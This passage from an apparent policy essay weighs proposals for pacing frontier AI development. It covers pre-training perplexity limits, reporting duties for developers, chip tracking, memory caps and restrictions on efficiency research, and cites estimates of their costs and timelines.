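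Comparing models' errors across companies would take some care. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the error per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 70, the one that divides it into 100 tokens averages 0.70 per token, while the one that divides it into 130 averages 0.54. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to agree on a shared text and keep it out of their training data.

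Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Kaplan argues that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could game it, and that a limit would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards. It learns to solve science problems and write code, and pre-training loss doesn't measure those gains.

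Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a capabilities index rose 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight scores, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially since companies would work harder on later training if they could not lower perplexity further.

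Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a limit on pre-training perplexity would be useful, but less so than other ways of slowing development. They would accept it as one part of a wider agreement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) also welcomes it as one measure among several, and quotes a commentator who thinks it is much better than compute because efficiency now drives so much of the progress.

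Perplexity therefore accounts for better pre-training, which compute thresholds miss, but like them it doesn't account for fine-tuning or extra compute during use. Outsiders can't estimate perplexity from chip purchases or electricity bills, so a regulator would need access to the model. An agreement among a few leading companies also would not bind anyone training on gaming cards.

### Rules for developers instead of models

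Regulators could also choose which companies to oversee and then examine everything those companies do. California already uses revenue to decide which frontier developers have the heaviest duties, but its law also requires a model above a compute threshold. Without that requirement, a large company would remain covered even if its next model took a tenth of the compute to train.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* shows what such oversight might include. The company proposes reporting how much of its research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its compute between uses. It also plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data so they can verify safety practices and report incidents.

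Reports like these could reveal automated AI research, one of Barnett's main concerns, even if no single training run crossed a threshold. Companies would have to give up some secrecy, and both they and the public would have to trust the evaluators. Unlike a low threshold, the reports would put no burden on small developers, but they would miss a dangerous model from one. If large developers reach new abilities first, as Pilz and colleagues expect, this approach initially covers the right companies but becomes less useful as those abilities spread.

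### Tracking chips and limiting memory

Barnett wants governments to start by finding out where AI chips are. *The Closing Window* recommends recording existing stocks, building location checks into new chips, and keeping chip production concentrated in a few factories. It also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases and offering them access through cloud companies instead, so that most hardware stays in large data centres.

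Ansari rates 20 ways of overseeing AI through hardware by how close they are to use, and some are possible now. Cloud companies already keep records of how many chips their customers use and for how long. Chip registries and location checks through software need more engineering but no fundamental research. Reliable counters inside chips, which would measure training compute directly, do not yet have working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to 4 years, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to spread widely.

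That adds up to between 5.5 and 8 years. At 3× annual progress, the earlier calculation gives 6.5 years before one gaming card could do work that takes 10^25 FLOP today. If both estimates are right, the counters might become common at about the time some of the training they are meant to measure no longer needs a data centre. At 1.5×, they would be in use for roughly 10 to 12 years before that happened. Either way, they would help only if they were in the chips people train on, and millions of gaming cards already in use don't have them.

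Extending tracking to gaming cards would make it less targeted. Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of advanced chips produced in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so governments can monitor them and leave nearly all other computing alone. They warn that wider controls would threaten privacy and concentrate power in whoever ran them. They also concede that training on many linked gaming cards cannot be ruled out, in which case governments may have to rely on other tools. Luo and colleagues have since trained a model on 96 linked gaming cards, though only a small one.

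A limit on memory would be narrower. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett mentions capping the total memory of any unmonitored cluster, mainly as a response to training spread across many small sites. Large models need a lot of memory wherever they are trained, so a cap could block some runs that a limit on speed would allow. Puro-2B's 96 cards have about 3 terabytes of memory in total, less than a third of what DeepSeek-V3's training state would need.

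The memory-saving methods described earlier weaken this link, and better algorithms could weaken it further by making models with fewer parameters more capable. A cap low enough to matter might also affect film studios, scientific laboratories and companies that only run AI models. It would be easier to justify for data-centre chips than for gaming PCs. A cap on gaming PCs would do little because one card already has too little memory for a large model.

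### Restricting efficiency research

Barnett's agreement would also restrict research into better training methods. Without that restriction, he argues, any compute limit would lose its effect, perhaps within months. Enforcers could track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He thinks this could be feasible because few people can advance the frontier, but it would fail if AI systems became able to do the research.

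Limiting researchers' access to compute might seem less intrusive. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied how such limits would have affected 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated how many FLOP the original paper's experiments took and how fast the researchers' hardware was. He then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under different limits.

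Even strict limits would have allowed about half of the innovations, whether they capped total operations at GPT-2's training compute or hardware at the equivalent of eight H100s. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of FLOP, often because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently and could be demonstrated without a full training run. Some of these still required a lot of hardware for a short time.

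Gaming cards would make such limits harder to enforce. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one RTX 5090 could perform in two days at Puro-2B's speed. Eight H100s have about the same peak 16-bit speed as 38 RTX 5090s. A government would therefore have to either count gaming cards, which would reduce privacy, or leave out hardware that can do useful research.

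The study could be wrong in either direction. It counts only experiments in the final papers, so it misses failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. Researchers working under a limit might also find ways to get the same result with less compute. And it treats all innovations equally, so it can't show whether the half that needed more compute produced most of the progress. Barnett found that the compute used for new innovations was growing about 2.5× a year, so limits could have more effect in future. If that trend continued, the median innovation in 2028, excluding those that take almost no compute, would take 10^24 FLOP.

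The success of the NanoGPT speedrun, where each run lasts minutes at most, suggests that a lot of useful research will remain cheap. Stopping work like this would require control over what people publish and run on ordinary computers. It would also take away methods that universities and small companies use to train harmless models. Barnett accepts that restrictions would delay AI's benefits along with its risks, and considers the trade-off worthwhile. That judgement depends on how likely a catastrophe seems, and neither of his papers estimates that likelihood.
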